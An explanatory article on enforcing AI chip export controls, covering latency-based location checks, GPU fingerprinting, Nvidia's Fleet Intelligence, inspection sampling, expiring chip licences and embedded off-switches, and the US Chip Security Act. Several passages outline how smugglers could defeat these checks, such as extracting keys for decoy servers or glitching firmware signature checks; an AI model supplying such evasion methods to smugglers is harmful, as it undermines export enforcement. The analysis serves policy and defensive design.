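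A slow reply is weak evidence of where a chip is, because internet traffic often takes detours and waits in queues. IAPS gives an average round trip of about 356 ms between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. A 356 ms reply puts the chip within 35,600 km, but nowhere on Earth is more than about 20,000 km away. IAPS therefore suggests a hard limit on reply time, since the regulator can't rule out that a chip that replies too slowly is in a restricted country. Chips in permitted countries would often miss a strict limit too, perhaps more than half the time.

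Location checks are much more precise when a measuring point is near the GPU. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tried the method on rented GPUs. In one measurement, the best reply showed only that the machine was within 3,168 km, so a GPU supposedly in Sofia could have been in Reykjavik. In another, 168 public measuring points placed a GPU within 44 km of its claimed data centre. The nearest point received a reply in 0.79 ms.

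An owner can delay a chip's reply, but under a hard time limit this only makes the chip fail the check. No signal can travel faster than light, but a private fibre line can be faster than ordinary internet traffic, so a regulator who relaxed the limit to suit typical delays would leave room for cheating. IAPS estimates that a private line between Kaliningrad in Russia and Gdansk in Poland, about 100 km apart, would cost $7,800 to $117,000 a month. An attacker who took over a landmark could also report false times.

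The system would be cheap by the standards of the chip industry. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) estimates that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The paper also notes that the method can't locate chips during shipping or storage, because a chip in a crate can't reply.

### When something else holds the key

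The reply time sets a maximum distance to whatever device holds the key, which may no longer be the chip. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, think an attacker might extract a GPU's key with an ion beam or a laser microscope.

An attacker who extracts a chip's key can set up the decoy that O'Gara and colleagues describe, which answers from a permitted place while the real chip works elsewhere. If the check tests only signatures and timing, the decoy doesn't have to be an AI chip. Someone with 1,000 extracted keys could load them all onto one ordinary server in Singapore and pass the location checks for all 1,000 chips.

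The clearest sign of a copied key is the same chip identity appearing in two distant places at nearly the same time. If landmarks in Frankfurt and Singapore each receive a valid reply from that identity within 5 ms, each signer is within 500 km of its landmark. The cities are about 10,000 km apart, so one chip can't have sent both replies within the same minute.

But the authority can detect a duplicate only if both copies answer. If a smuggler disconnects the original chip from the landmarks, the authority sees only one identity, replying on time from the right country. Looking for duplicates would mainly catch careless smugglers and thieves who sell the same key to several buyers or copy the key of a chip that its honest owner still uses.

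A chip that stops responding is a weaker sign, because chips also break, lose their connection or go into storage. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at a US supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, about 4,500 of every million chips would stop responding each year for innocent reasons. An authority could ask owners to hand in failed chips, which would make it harder to pass off a smuggled one as broken. A missing response can reveal ordinary smuggling, where nobody has tampered with the key, but a decoy removes that sign as well.

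### Recognising the chip by its behaviour

To catch a decoy, the verifier can test the hardware as well as the key. GPUs of the same model differ slightly because manufacturing is imperfect. *DRAWNAPART* (2022) used such differences to recognise PCs and mobile devices through their web browsers.

Tee and Happel apply the idea to location checks. Before a chip goes on sale, someone runs a test program on it and records the results. A server later has the chip run the program again and compares the new result with the record. The program makes the GPU's processing units race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it varies from chip to chip. The server also sends a seed, a number that determines which threads race and how long each one waits. A new seed produces a different result, so the owner can't reuse an old one.

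The program was tested on 24 rented Nvidia H200 GPUs, with ten runs per GPU for each of two seeds, or 480 runs in total. For each GPU and seed, eight runs served as the record and the other two as tests. A single test run matched the right GPU 98.8% of the time. Taking the better match from the two test runs identified the right GPU every time.

The fingerprint test's main weakness is that it takes about 2.9 seconds, much longer than a ping. Forwarding the request to a chip 1,000 km away would add only 10 ms, or about 0.3%. Tee and Happel warn that an attacker might save that much time by overclocking the chip or improving the code. A decoy could then answer the ping with the stolen key, forward the fingerprint test to the smuggled chip and return a genuine result.

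Even so, the test would make smuggling more awkward. A chip in an isolated cluster could not respond, so the smuggler would have to keep every diverted chip connected. The smuggler would also have to interrupt each chip's work whenever it was tested.

Alpay and Alpay's certificates are meant to help customers who rent a GPU check whether the provider has swapped it for another. "Unprivileged" means the customer needs no special access to the machine and no key from the manufacturer. A program measures how long each processing unit takes to reach different parts of the GPU's memory, which depends on the chip's layout. The certificate contains a summary of these timings and the network measurements, and a verifier can check it without a GPU.

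This method distinguishes GPU models well. In the timings, the V100's memory appears as a single block, while the H200 divides into two halves with 66 processing units each and the B200 into two halves with 74 each. It would therefore be hard to pass off a cheap card as a B200.

The evidence that GPU fingerprinting can identify individual chips is much weaker. The 100% result comes from telling an RTX 5090 from an RTX PRO 6000, which are different products with different numbers of processing units. Alpay and Alpay did not compare two chips of the same model, and they rely on earlier research to argue that the method could tell them apart. They also accept that whoever controls the machine can refuse to run the program.

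### Years of use and a million similar chips

Neither method has been tested over years of use. Alpay and Alpay ran one GPU at full load for six hours, at a median temperature of 62 °C, and its timings barely changed. This is encouraging, but a data-centre chip works for years and may move to a hotter building. Tee and Happel list ageing, transport, restarts and temperature among the factors that still need testing.

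Browser research offers mixed evidence on whether GPU fingerprints stay stable. *DRAWNAPART* reports that its fingerprints withstood changing conditions. But according to Bitdefender's *Researchers discover how to use GPU based fingerprinting for user tracking*, adding them to an existing tracking method extended the average tracking time only from 17.5 days to 28. An authority might handle slow changes by updating a chip's record after every successful check, but a chip that had spent a year in storage might no longer match.

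A million chips of the same model would be a far harder test than 24. If 1.2% of single runs still gave the wrong answer, checking each chip once would produce 12,000 errors. Checks that used two runs made no errors in the experiment, but the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy extends down to 98.5%, so the result is consistent with as many as 15,000 errors per million checks.

Because the chip sends its claimed identity, the server would only have to compare the result with that chip's record, rather than search a million records. The server would still need a threshold for how large a difference to accept. Tee and Happel found that results from the same GPU occasionally varied a lot, so a strict threshold would reject some genuine chips, while a loose one might accept a similar chip as a substitute.

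Registration seems practical. Weekly checks for five years would use 260 seeds, and at eight runs per seed, as in the experiment, registering a chip would take about 1.7 hours. Chips already in use are a bigger problem, because a smuggler could register a substitute chip from the start.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has a tool for monitoring GPUs after sale, which it announced in December 2025 as optional software that customers would install themselves. The company said that its GPUs contain no tracking hardware or kill switches. An Nvidia official said the tool would estimate a chip's location from delays in communication with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* (2025).

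Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool has been generally available since May 2026. According to Nvidia, the customer installs a small open-source program on each server, which reports power use, temperature, workload, errors and network links to Nvidia's cloud service. The program can't change the machine's settings. The service also checks a signed attestation of each GPU's firmware daily or on request, but only for the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, gets monitoring without attestation.

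Nvidia's launch article mentions location only as a way for customers to group their machines. A label the customer chooses is poor evidence of where a chip is, and a signed, timed reply would be much better.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia said that the tool covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that its staff would continue to check customers' sites after delivery. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the records feed into audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces US export controls.

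The announcement came just before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to Congress about smuggling. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Huang admitted some Nvidia chips had ended up in China, but said in his defence that Nvidia hadn't known.

AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) cites a CNAS estimate that smugglers took about 100,000 export-controlled GPUs into China in 2024. The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from tens of thousands to a million.

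Making the tool compulsory should make missing reports more informative. While it was optional, a GPU that didn't report wasn't unusual. If a neocloud must use it, Nvidia can ask about any chip that never appears or stops reporting. But the requirement doesn't cover a front company that buys servers supposedly for its own use.

*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that an American server supplier with customers in Malaysia told Martin it would gladly adopt the tool if that helped it get export approval. Buyers elsewhere might also be willing, which would extend the tool's coverage without a new rule.

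### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors can also check for chips in person, which doesn't depend on keys or firmware. They pick serial numbers at random from a register and ask to see those chips.

If a share *p* of the chips is missing, the chance that *n* random checks all find a chip in place is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The auditor needs enough checks to bring this below 5%. If 1% of the chips are missing, that takes 299 checks, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05.

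| Share of chips missing | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one missing |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Once a fleet is large, its size hardly affects these numbers. The same 299 checks would be enough for 100,000 chips or a million, while a fleet of 1,000 with ten missing would need 258. Small thefts are much harder to find. If eight chips, enough to fill a typical AI server, were missing from a fleet of 100,000, the auditor would have to check about 31,000.

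The calculation assumes that inspectors always recognise a missing chip. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment in which prosecutors accuse three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly used dummy servers with false labels and serial numbers to stand in for machines that were already gone. If dummies fooled inspectors half the time, the auditor would need about twice as many checks, and if they fooled inspectors every time, no number of checks would be enough.

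Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking serial numbers first, then asking some chips to switch on and prove their identity cryptographically. A dummy could pass that test if it contained a small computer with an extracted key. Fingerprinting might be more useful in an inspection than over the internet, because an inspector could disconnect the server from every network before running the program. The dummy then could not forward the test to the real chip, and the 2.9-second running time would not matter.

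An inspection also shows only where a chip is that day. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek reportedly used chips that smugglers had installed in data centres abroad, then dismantled and shipped to China after they passed inspection (Bloomberg, *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says*, 2025).

Avellar and Grunewald also propose random return requests. The owner would have 24 to 48 hours to bring a particular chip to a nearby US embassy or trade office, which would be difficult if the chip were already in another country. The agency could choose chips from hundreds of sites without sending anyone there, but embassy staff would need training to recognise fakes.

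### Missing chips and leaked keys

Evidence that a chip is missing does little to show whether anyone has its key, and a key can leak while the chip stays in its rack.

| Observation | Is the chip missing? | Has its key leaked? |
|---|---|---|
| The chip stops answering | Possibly, but it may have failed or lost its connection | No evidence |
| Inspectors can't find the chip | Almost certainly, if the register is correct | No evidence |
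| The same identity answers from two distant places at once | Unclear | Almost certainly |
| The signature is valid but the fingerprint doesn't match | Possibly | Probably, if the fingerprint is reliable |
| Inspectors can't find the chip, but its identity still passes location checks | Yes, from its registered site | Probably, unless the chip is somewhere nearby |

The last combination could expose a decoy that has replaced the original chip without creating a duplicate. An auditor should therefore run a location check during the inspection. If the chip is absent but a reply still arrives within 1 ms, the device that signed it is within 100 km.

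If a chip is missing but its key is intact, the authority should question the owner and refuse further licences. If the key has leaked, the authority should revoke the certificate, even if that leaves an honest owner with an unusable chip. Finding even one decoy would also justify inspecting every other chip the same buyer registered, since whoever extracted one key can probably extract more.

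## Operating licences that expire: firmware designs and embedded off-switches

Even when an authority knows which chip is missing, it can't rely on a shutdown command to stop it, because whoever holds the chip controls what reaches it. A smuggler can disconnect the chip from the internet and keep it in a shielded room at an address the authority doesn't know. For this reason, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* rejects an "off" signal in favour of a dead man's switch, which works like the pedal a train driver has to keep pressing to stop the train from braking.

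If a chip needs an operating licence, it stops working when the licence expires, so isolating it doesn't help a smuggler and the authority doesn't have to find it. Reports from CNAS and RAND set out this idea for AI chips in January 2024. The CNAS report compared the licences to product keys for commercial software. Neither report gave a detailed design.

### A licence that firmware checks

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes a simple version that a manufacturer could add to existing chips through a firmware update. Each licence is a small signed file containing a chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that time the chip's operations. The allowance in Petrie's example is 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in just under a week.

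1. When the chip starts, its firmware looks in memory for an unused licence.
2. The firmware checks that the licence is for this chip, that its number is higher than that of any licence already used, and that the allowance is plausible. It also checks the signature against the regulator's public key.
3. If everything is in order, the firmware permanently records the licence number and adds the allowance to a meter.
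4. The meter counts down while the chip runs. At zero the chip stops and looks for another licence, and if there is none it refuses to compute.

Petrie chose to measure clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they roughly track running time. Chips also tend to have several clocks, which the firmware could compare to detect tampering. O'Gara and colleagues list other things to measure, including energy use and memory traffic, and note that using more than one measure would make readings harder to fake.

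The identity number ties each licence to one chip. The rising licence number stops the owner from reusing a licence on that chip, but only if nobody can restore the chip's memory to an earlier state. Petrie's most secure option is to record each licence by blowing tiny fuses, which nobody can reset. But a chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare fuses. At one fuse per licence, 100 fuses would last five years only if licences ran for at least 18 days on average. Switching the chip off also wastes the rest of the current licence, so a chip that restarted often would run out of fuses sooner.

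An owner could also save up licences for a time when the regulator stops issuing them. Petrie suggests that before issuing more licences, the regulator ask for an attestation that the chip has used its earlier ones.

Petrie infers from Nvidia's product documents that the H100 already has the most important protections. It runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed, and it can block a return to an older version. Petrie estimated in 2024 that a proof of concept would take three months, a sturdier version six, and deployment about a year. Owners of chips already sold would still have to install the update. Petrie proposes making installation a condition of the warranty or of easier export approval for future purchases, but a smuggler who already has the chips may not care about either.

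Anyone who gets unauthorised firmware onto the chip removes the lock completely. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes the usual method, in which the attacker replaces the firmware and then disturbs the chip's power supply at the exact moment the chip checks the firmware's signature. If the chip has no protection against this, the check can wrongly pass.

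### Thousands of locks on one chip

Petrie's later design, in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, builds thousands of copies of the lock into the chip's silicon. Each copy, called a security block, is a small circuit that works independently and controls something the chip needs, such as part of the addition circuitry or a switch that routes data.

1. When the chip powers on, the block's allowance is zero and the part it controls doesn't work.
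2. The block generates a nonce, a 128-bit random number, from electrical noise. The chip's owner passes it to the licensing authority.
3. If the authority approves, it signs a licence for that nonce and returns it.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuitry. If the signature is valid, the block increases its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero the block stops its part of the chip, and the chip's calculations go wrong.

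Most of the block's circuitry checks signatures. A published circuit for ECDSA, a widely used signature standard, has fewer than 9,000 logic gates, or about 36,000 transistors at four per gate. A random number generator can take as few as 70 more. The whole block therefore needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, and 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion.

The attacker has to disable thousands of blocks without breaking the circuitry beside them, whereas attackers normally need only one attack to succeed. Suppose an attacker could safely disable any one block 99.9% of the time. If each attempt were independent, the chance of safely disabling all 10,000 would be about one in 22,000. According to the paper, the features of the newest chips are also too small for most of the ion-beam tools used to edit circuits.

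### Why a copied licence is useless

A licence is valid only for the nonce that the authority signed. Every other block, on the same chip or another, has generated a different nonce and will reject the licence. The original block will also reject it if someone presents it again, because by then the block has a new nonce.

This works only if nonces practically never repeat. The paper estimates the risk for a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, renewing twice a day for five years. Those figures give 3.65 × 10¹² licences, but the paper prints 36 × 10¹², which would be right for 10,000 blocks per chip. The chance that a new nonce matches that of an existing licence is about one in 10²⁶ with the correct total and one in 10²⁵ with the printed total, so the error doesn't change the paper's conclusion.

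Nor would it help an attacker to photograph every transistor, because the block holds only the authority's public key, which can't sign a licence.

The drawback is that the authority can't tell which chip a random nonce came from, so it can't refuse one particular chip. Because the block has no private key to sign its request with, the authority has to take the owner's word. A smuggler could submit nonces from a diverted chip and claim they came from a registered chip that had in fact broken down.

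A variant in the same paper would solve this by replacing the block's random nonce with one that combines a permanent block number and a counter that goes up after each licence. The authority could then look up the block number and know that the licence will work only on that block. The counter would need about 2,000 one-way memory bits for five years of daily licences. The chip could instead sign its requests with a device key, but that would again give attackers a secret to extract.

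The paper recommends mixing several kinds of block on each chip, partly because a large quantum computer could break ECDSA. Such a break would matter more for hardware than for software because, as Ansari notes, when a cryptographic method built into hardware becomes unsafe, the owner has to replace the hardware.

One kind of block would use no cryptography. It would share 10,000 secret bits with the authority. Each nonce would specify 50 of them, and a valid licence would supply their values. After about 100 licences, an eavesdropper could know half the secret. The paper calculates that an attacker would then have to guess the remaining 25 bits of an answer, which would take about a year at one guess a second.

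That seems optimistic, because if the attacker can keep requesting new nonces, some will require mostly bits that are already known. On average the attacker would need about 1.8 million attempts, or three weeks at the same speed. The authority could use a longer secret or request more bits each time.

### What the locks leave open

The odds of one in 22,000 depend on the blocks failing independently, but identical blocks may not. A design mistake would appear in all 10,000 blocks of every chip of that model. If an attacker could make one block repeat a nonce, for example, the same method would probably work on all of them. An attacker might also find a way to run useful work on parts of the chip that no block controls.

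The paper's countermeasures include auditing the chip's layout, making blocks check their licences at random times so that one disturbance can't affect them all, and taking sample chips apart to look for backdoors. These reduce the risk, but nobody can patch a circuit after the chip has left the factory.

Another approach is to put a single controlling processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure. Ansari considers this easier to protect physically than thousands of blocks spread across the chip, but it creates a single point of failure. The processor would also have to handle all the data entering or leaving the AI chip, and nobody has published an estimate of how much that would slow the chip down. The cheapest approach is to adapt the performance counters that the H100 already has. Ansari rates it the weakest, because engineers designed the counters for debugging, and firmware can access them.

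Even a perfect lock opens for any valid licence, however the owner got it. A front company that claims its chips are in Malaysia can renew their licences from there while the chips run in China. The request is sent as an ordinary file, which contains no evidence of where the chip is. Petrie acknowledges that smugglers would have to make false applications, and suggests that the regulator carry out surprise inspections and refuse licences for any chips it can't find. Licensing can't replace location checks and inspections, but it makes them more useful because the regulator can act on the results.

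Chips without the mechanism will also be around for years. Petrie and Aarne guess that adding new security hardware to all the leading designs would take one to four years. They expect the older chips to stay useful for developing the most advanced models for another 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new generation launches. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers start work.

Rapid growth in the industry helps with the second part. If the total capacity of AI chips doubled every nine months, as Epoch AI finds for new sales, chips sold before the change would make up a quarter of all capacity after 18 months and about 6% after three years. But waiting nine months to begin would double the amount of unlocked capacity. The old chips would also keep working, and smugglers would have a good reason to prefer them.

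*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) also proposes that chips periodically confirm their status to a trusted authority. It treats firmware measures as an addition to export controls, with the modest goal of reducing the number of working smuggled chips. That seems the right standard for a first version, because a firmware lock that only a well-equipped laboratory can break would still stop most buyers of smuggled chips.

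### Choosing the licence period

A short licence quickly stops a chip that is refused renewal, but gives honest owners less time to cope when the licensing service fails. Suppose each licence lasts 14 days and chips renew every seven. A chip that renews just before the authority decides to refuse it can run for 14 more days. If the service fails just as a chip is about to renew, that chip has seven days left, so an outage of up to seven days stops no chips.

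The table gives the same calculation for other periods, with chips always renewing halfway through.

| Licence period | Chips renew every | Longest a refused chip can keep running | Longest outage that strands no chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 12 hours | 1 day | 12 hours |
| 14 days | 7 days | 14 days | 7 days |
| 90 days | 45 days | 90 days | 45 days |

Renewing more often lets honest owners' chips survive longer outages without helping the smuggler. Chips with 14-day licences that renewed every day could survive a 13-day outage. But no chip can survive an outage longer than its licence, so an authority that wants honest chips to survive a month without service has to let chips it refuses to renew run for at least a month. A complete outage as long as Play Integrity's 15-day incident would stop every chip on a 14-day licence, however often it renewed.

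These figures assume that the chips run without interruption. In the embedded design, a block's allowance resets to zero whenever the chip loses power. If a data centre lost power while the licensing service was down, its chips couldn't restart until the service came back, even if they had been on 90-day licences. The firmware design can keep a spare licence in memory for such cases, but a spare 14-day licence would also let a refused chip run for up to 28 days.

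The allowance is a fixed amount of computation, so a chip that runs half the time can stretch 14 days' worth over 28 days. The chip does no more computing in total, but the authority has to wait longer to be sure that it has stopped.

In the embedded design, each licence adds to the block's allowance instead of replacing it. If the authority issued 14 days' worth every seven days, a chip would gain a spare week each time, and after a year it could run for another year without a new licence. After the first licence, the authority should therefore issue only seven days' worth at a time. A chip that sat idle would still build up a reserve, so it would be safer to cap the block's total allowance as well.

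Short licences also mean more signing. A million chips with 10,000 blocks each would need 10 billion signatures per renewal. That is about 16,500 a second for weekly renewals and 230,000 a second for renewals every 12 hours.

For isolated clusters, the main burden is moving data. The paper estimates that a chip would send out about 10 kB of nonces. At 16 bytes per nonce, that is enough for a chip with fewer than 1,000 blocks. A chip with 10,000 blocks would send 160 kB, and a cluster of 10,000 such chips would have to export 1.6 GB at every renewal. Security staff couldn't easily check those files for stolen data, because encrypted data looks the same as random numbers. Firmware licences avoid this problem because the owner can email the regulator a list of identity numbers and doesn't need a new number from each chip at every renewal.

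The best licence period depends on the purpose. Over a four-year working life, a chip does about 1% of its computing in 14 days and about 6% in 90. If the aim is to make smuggled chips a bad investment, either period is short enough, and discovering that a chip is missing may well take longer than waiting for its licence to expire. If inspectors took six months to notice, shortening the licence from 90 days to 14 would reduce the smuggler's total use from about nine months to six and a half.

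Petrie also wants regulators to be able to halt chips if someone discovers that a kind of AI system is very dangerous. With 90-day licences, a developer who had just renewed could finish a three-month training run after the authority had ordered a stop. Licences lasting a few days would work better for this purpose, but they would need a very reliable licensing service. An authority could issue long licences in normal times and shorter ones when it expected danger, although licences it had already issued would stay valid until they expired.

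### If someone steals the signing key

The closest precedent for the theft of a licensing authority's private key comes from High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP), which encrypts video on the cable between a disc player and a television. HDCP also lets each device check that the other has a licence from the central authority.

HDCP's authority used one master key to calculate a private key for every device. *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* (Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues, 2001) showed that anyone with the keys of 40 suitable devices could work out the master key in seconds. Each private key was a simple linear function of the matching public key, so every pair gave an attacker another set of equations for the numbers that made up the master key. Manufacturers could buy 10,000 key pairs for $16,000, which in effect gave each of them the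 master key.

HDCP's weakness came from saving space. Its designers told the researchers that it had to fit in fewer than 10,000 gates, so the designers invented their own method instead of using a standard one. The embedded off-switch has a similar gate limit, but the compact ECDSA circuit lets it use a well-tested standard.

HDCP also had a list of revoked devices, and Crosby and colleagues explained why it would become useless. Someone with the master key could create new identities that weren't on the list. A pirate device could even copy the identity of whichever device it was connected to, so no list could block it.

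In September 2010 somebody posted the HDCP master key online. Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak* explained that, if the key was genuine, anyone could eavesdrop on the encrypted video or make unlicensed devices that passed as licensed ones. Dark Reading's *Intel Confirms HDCP Encryption Key Leak* reported that Intel, which had developed HDCP, confirmed within days that the key was genuine. TechSpot reported that Intel still expected HDCP to remain effective, because several hundred licensed companies would keep using it and Intel could take legal action against anyone who sold a device to get round it. Schneier (2010), in *Master HDCP Key Cracked*, quoted a prediction that the need for custom hardware would slow pirates down.

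The mathematical part of this failure shouldn't recur. With a sound signature method, nobody can calculate the private key from the public one, however many chips or licences they collect. A thief would have to get the private key from the authority by breaking in or bribing someone.

But a leaked signing key would do more damage. A forged licence is only a file, so the thief could sign nonces for customers anywhere over the internet without manufacturing anything. Intel could threaten electronics companies with lawsuits, but such threats would be less likely to deter smugglers, who are already breaking the law.

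Repairing the damage would also be hard. In the embedded design, the public key is part of the silicon, so a chip that accepts licences signed with the stolen key will accept them for the rest of its working life. In the firmware design, the manufacturer could replace the public key with an update, but someone with smuggled chips and a supply of forged licences would not install it.

The firmware design also depends on a second key, which the manufacturer uses to sign firmware. Petrie warns that a thief who had this key, or an employee with access to it, could produce official-looking firmware without the lock.

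### Protecting the key

The usual first defence is a hardware security module, a device that stores a private key and signs messages without releasing the key. An intruder in the authority's network could not copy the key, but might still get the module to sign any message until someone noticed.

Licences tied to nonces limit the damage from such an intrusion. The intruder can get licences only for nonces that chips have already generated, and those licences run out, provided the blocks have a maximum allowance. Firmware licences are easier to abuse because their contents are predictable. In one night, the intruder could sign years of consecutively numbered licences for every smuggled chip whose identity number they knew.

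The authority also has to avoid losing the key. If an attacker or a fire destroyed every copy, nobody could renew any licence and all the chips would stop working permanently. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends keeping encrypted backups in different places, but each backup is another copy that a thief could steal.

Splitting the signing key among several organisations helps protect against both theft and loss. Suppose five organisations each hold a share, and any three can sign together. If a thief had a 1% chance of stealing each share, and the thefts were independent, the chance of getting at least three would be about one in 100,000. If each organisation instead held a complete copy of the key, the chance of stealing at least one would be about 5%. The organisations could also lose any two shares and still sign. In practice the thefts might not be independent, for example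 if all five organisations bought the same flawed security module. Petrie suggests a similar rule requiring two-thirds of the approved regulators to sign, but choosing which organisations to approve is a political question.

Using a separate key for each batch of chips would also limit the damage. If a million chips were divided into ten equal batches, a thief with one key could unlock 100,000 of them. The keys would have to be stored in different places, or one burglary could expose them all. In the embedded design, each batch would need a slightly different circuit pattern for its public key, so the batches would probably be few and large.

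### What exists in 2026

Companies already sell several of the parts needed for expiring licences, including the firmware protections in the H100. O'Gara and colleagues cite the commercial example of Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy licences to unlock certain processor functions.

Nvidia licenses the software that divides a GPU among several virtual machines. A virtual machine that can't get a licence runs at full speed for 20 minutes and then slows down. For data centres with no outside connection, Nvidia offers a licence server that staff load by hand with files from its website, so this kind of licensing can work at isolated sites. But Nvidia enforces these licences through software, against business customers who would generally rather pay than break the rules. The scheme is therefore little evidence of how well a lock would withstand a determined attacker with the chip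 in a laboratory.

Researchers have designed the compact signature circuit and the random number generator separately. Nobody appears to have combined them into a security block on an AI accelerator, or to have tested whether an attacker could defeat thousands of blocks at once. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* presents a design that exists only on paper, and notes that adding the blocks could complicate the chip's layout and would need substantial help from chip makers.

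CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to make their chips secure enough, and Ansari cites a further four years for the new chips to become widespread. Shared control is less developed. Ansari rates it as speculative, with no prototype, and lists basic unanswered questions, such as what happens when one of the parties doesn't respond.

The firmware version could have come much sooner, but the year Petrie allowed for it has passed and no chip maker appears to have released such firmware. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence monitors chips but can't switch them off.

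## The Chip Security Act and the question of who may revoke

US law does not require the locks that Petrie and others have designed. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress in December 2026, would require checks on whether exported AI chips have gone to forbidden countries. It would not expressly give anyone the power to switch a chip off.

Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, introduced the Chip Security Act in the House in May 2025, and it has sponsors from both parties. According to Huizenga's *UNANIMOUS*, the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it 42 to 0 in March 2026.

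### From committee to the defence bill

Congress has passed a defence authorization bill every year for more than half a century, so lawmakers often attach other measures to it. In June 2026 Huizenga offered a version of the Chip Security Act as an amendment to the House's defence bill.

On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other measures to the defense bill. This seems to have removed the last political obstacle to including the Act, since Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that no other lawmaker's approval was outstanding. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico as saying that Scott had not previously signalled support.

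The Chip Security Act is not yet law. On 4 December congressional leaders were still expected to release the final text within days. Both chambers must then pass it and the president must sign it. The final wording may differ from the versions described here.

One of the other two measures, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block export licences for other advanced chips. An export licence is permission to ship a chip and doesn't affect whether the chip runs after it arrives. The third measure, the MATCH Act, concerns chipmaking machines.

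### What would count as a security mechanism

The committee's text would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for every AI chip that someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The definition is broad. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), the June version, lists four kinds:

- regular inspections or inventories at the site where Commerce has approved the chip's use
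- regular declarations by a US-headquartered company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that it has accounted for all its chips
- location checks in which a trusted landmark server pings the chip
- anything else that Commerce decides can show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip

People, not chips, make the declarations that the bill calls "attestations". The company must also certify that it keeps continuous and secure control of the chips, including when it repairs or disposes of them. An American cloud company with a data centre in Malaysia might therefore comply without changing its chips.

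Commerce would choose among these mechanisms after consulting the State, Defense and Energy Departments. It could set different requirements for different regions and companies. The bill would also allow, but not require, Commerce to keep a register of every exported chip's location and current user. Random inspections would need such a register.

The deadlines in the June version are long. The last column assumes that the president signs the bill in late December 2026.

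| Step | Deadline | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce recommends mechanisms to Congress | 210 days after enactment | July 2027 |
| Commerce proposes rules | 270 days after enactment | September 2027 |
| Exported chips must have a mechanism | 1 year after enactment | December 2027 |
| Commerce first assesses stronger mechanisms | 2 years after enactment | December 2028 |
| Commerce may require the stronger mechanisms | 2 years after that assessment | December 2030 |

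The Act's requirements have weakened since 2025. The original Senate bill would have required location verification within 180 days. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compares the committee's text with the 2025 version and suspects that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines. Rehman also objects that the inspections need only be "periodic", which would let owners prepare for them. This criticism is fair, since smugglers reportedly moved DeepSeek's chips to China after an inspection. Commerce could still require surprise inspections, and it could act well before its deadlines.

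The committee's text required Commerce's final rule to include a duty to report any chip whose mechanism failed to confirm that the chip had not been diverted. The June version weakened the bill again by changing "includes" to "may include", which made this duty optional for Commerce. If Commerce did require such reports, many would be about broken chips.

Commerce could also waive any of the requirements, but only if it found that they unduly burdened US competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and that its other export powers could not deal with foreign competition. It would have to send Congress a quantitative justification 30 days in advance.

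The rules would not apply to chips inside the United States. Apparently, they also would not apply to chips already abroad unless their owners re-exported or transferred them.

### Whether Commerce could disable a chip

The bill penalizes people and companies that break export rules, and no provision mentions revoking a chip's key or stopping the chip from computing. The CAIS Action Fund, the Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm and a supporter of the bill, goes further in *The Chip Security Act*, which states that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. A summary by FDD Action (2026), another supporter, which lobbies for a tougher policy on China, similarly describes a clause ensuring that the mechanisms "do not affect the functionality" of chips.

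Both overstate what the clause does. It provides that nothing in the bill may be construed to "direct" Commerce to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which makes a chip work only in certain places. So the bill does not order Commerce to require a kill switch, but the clause does not forbid Commerce from requiring one.

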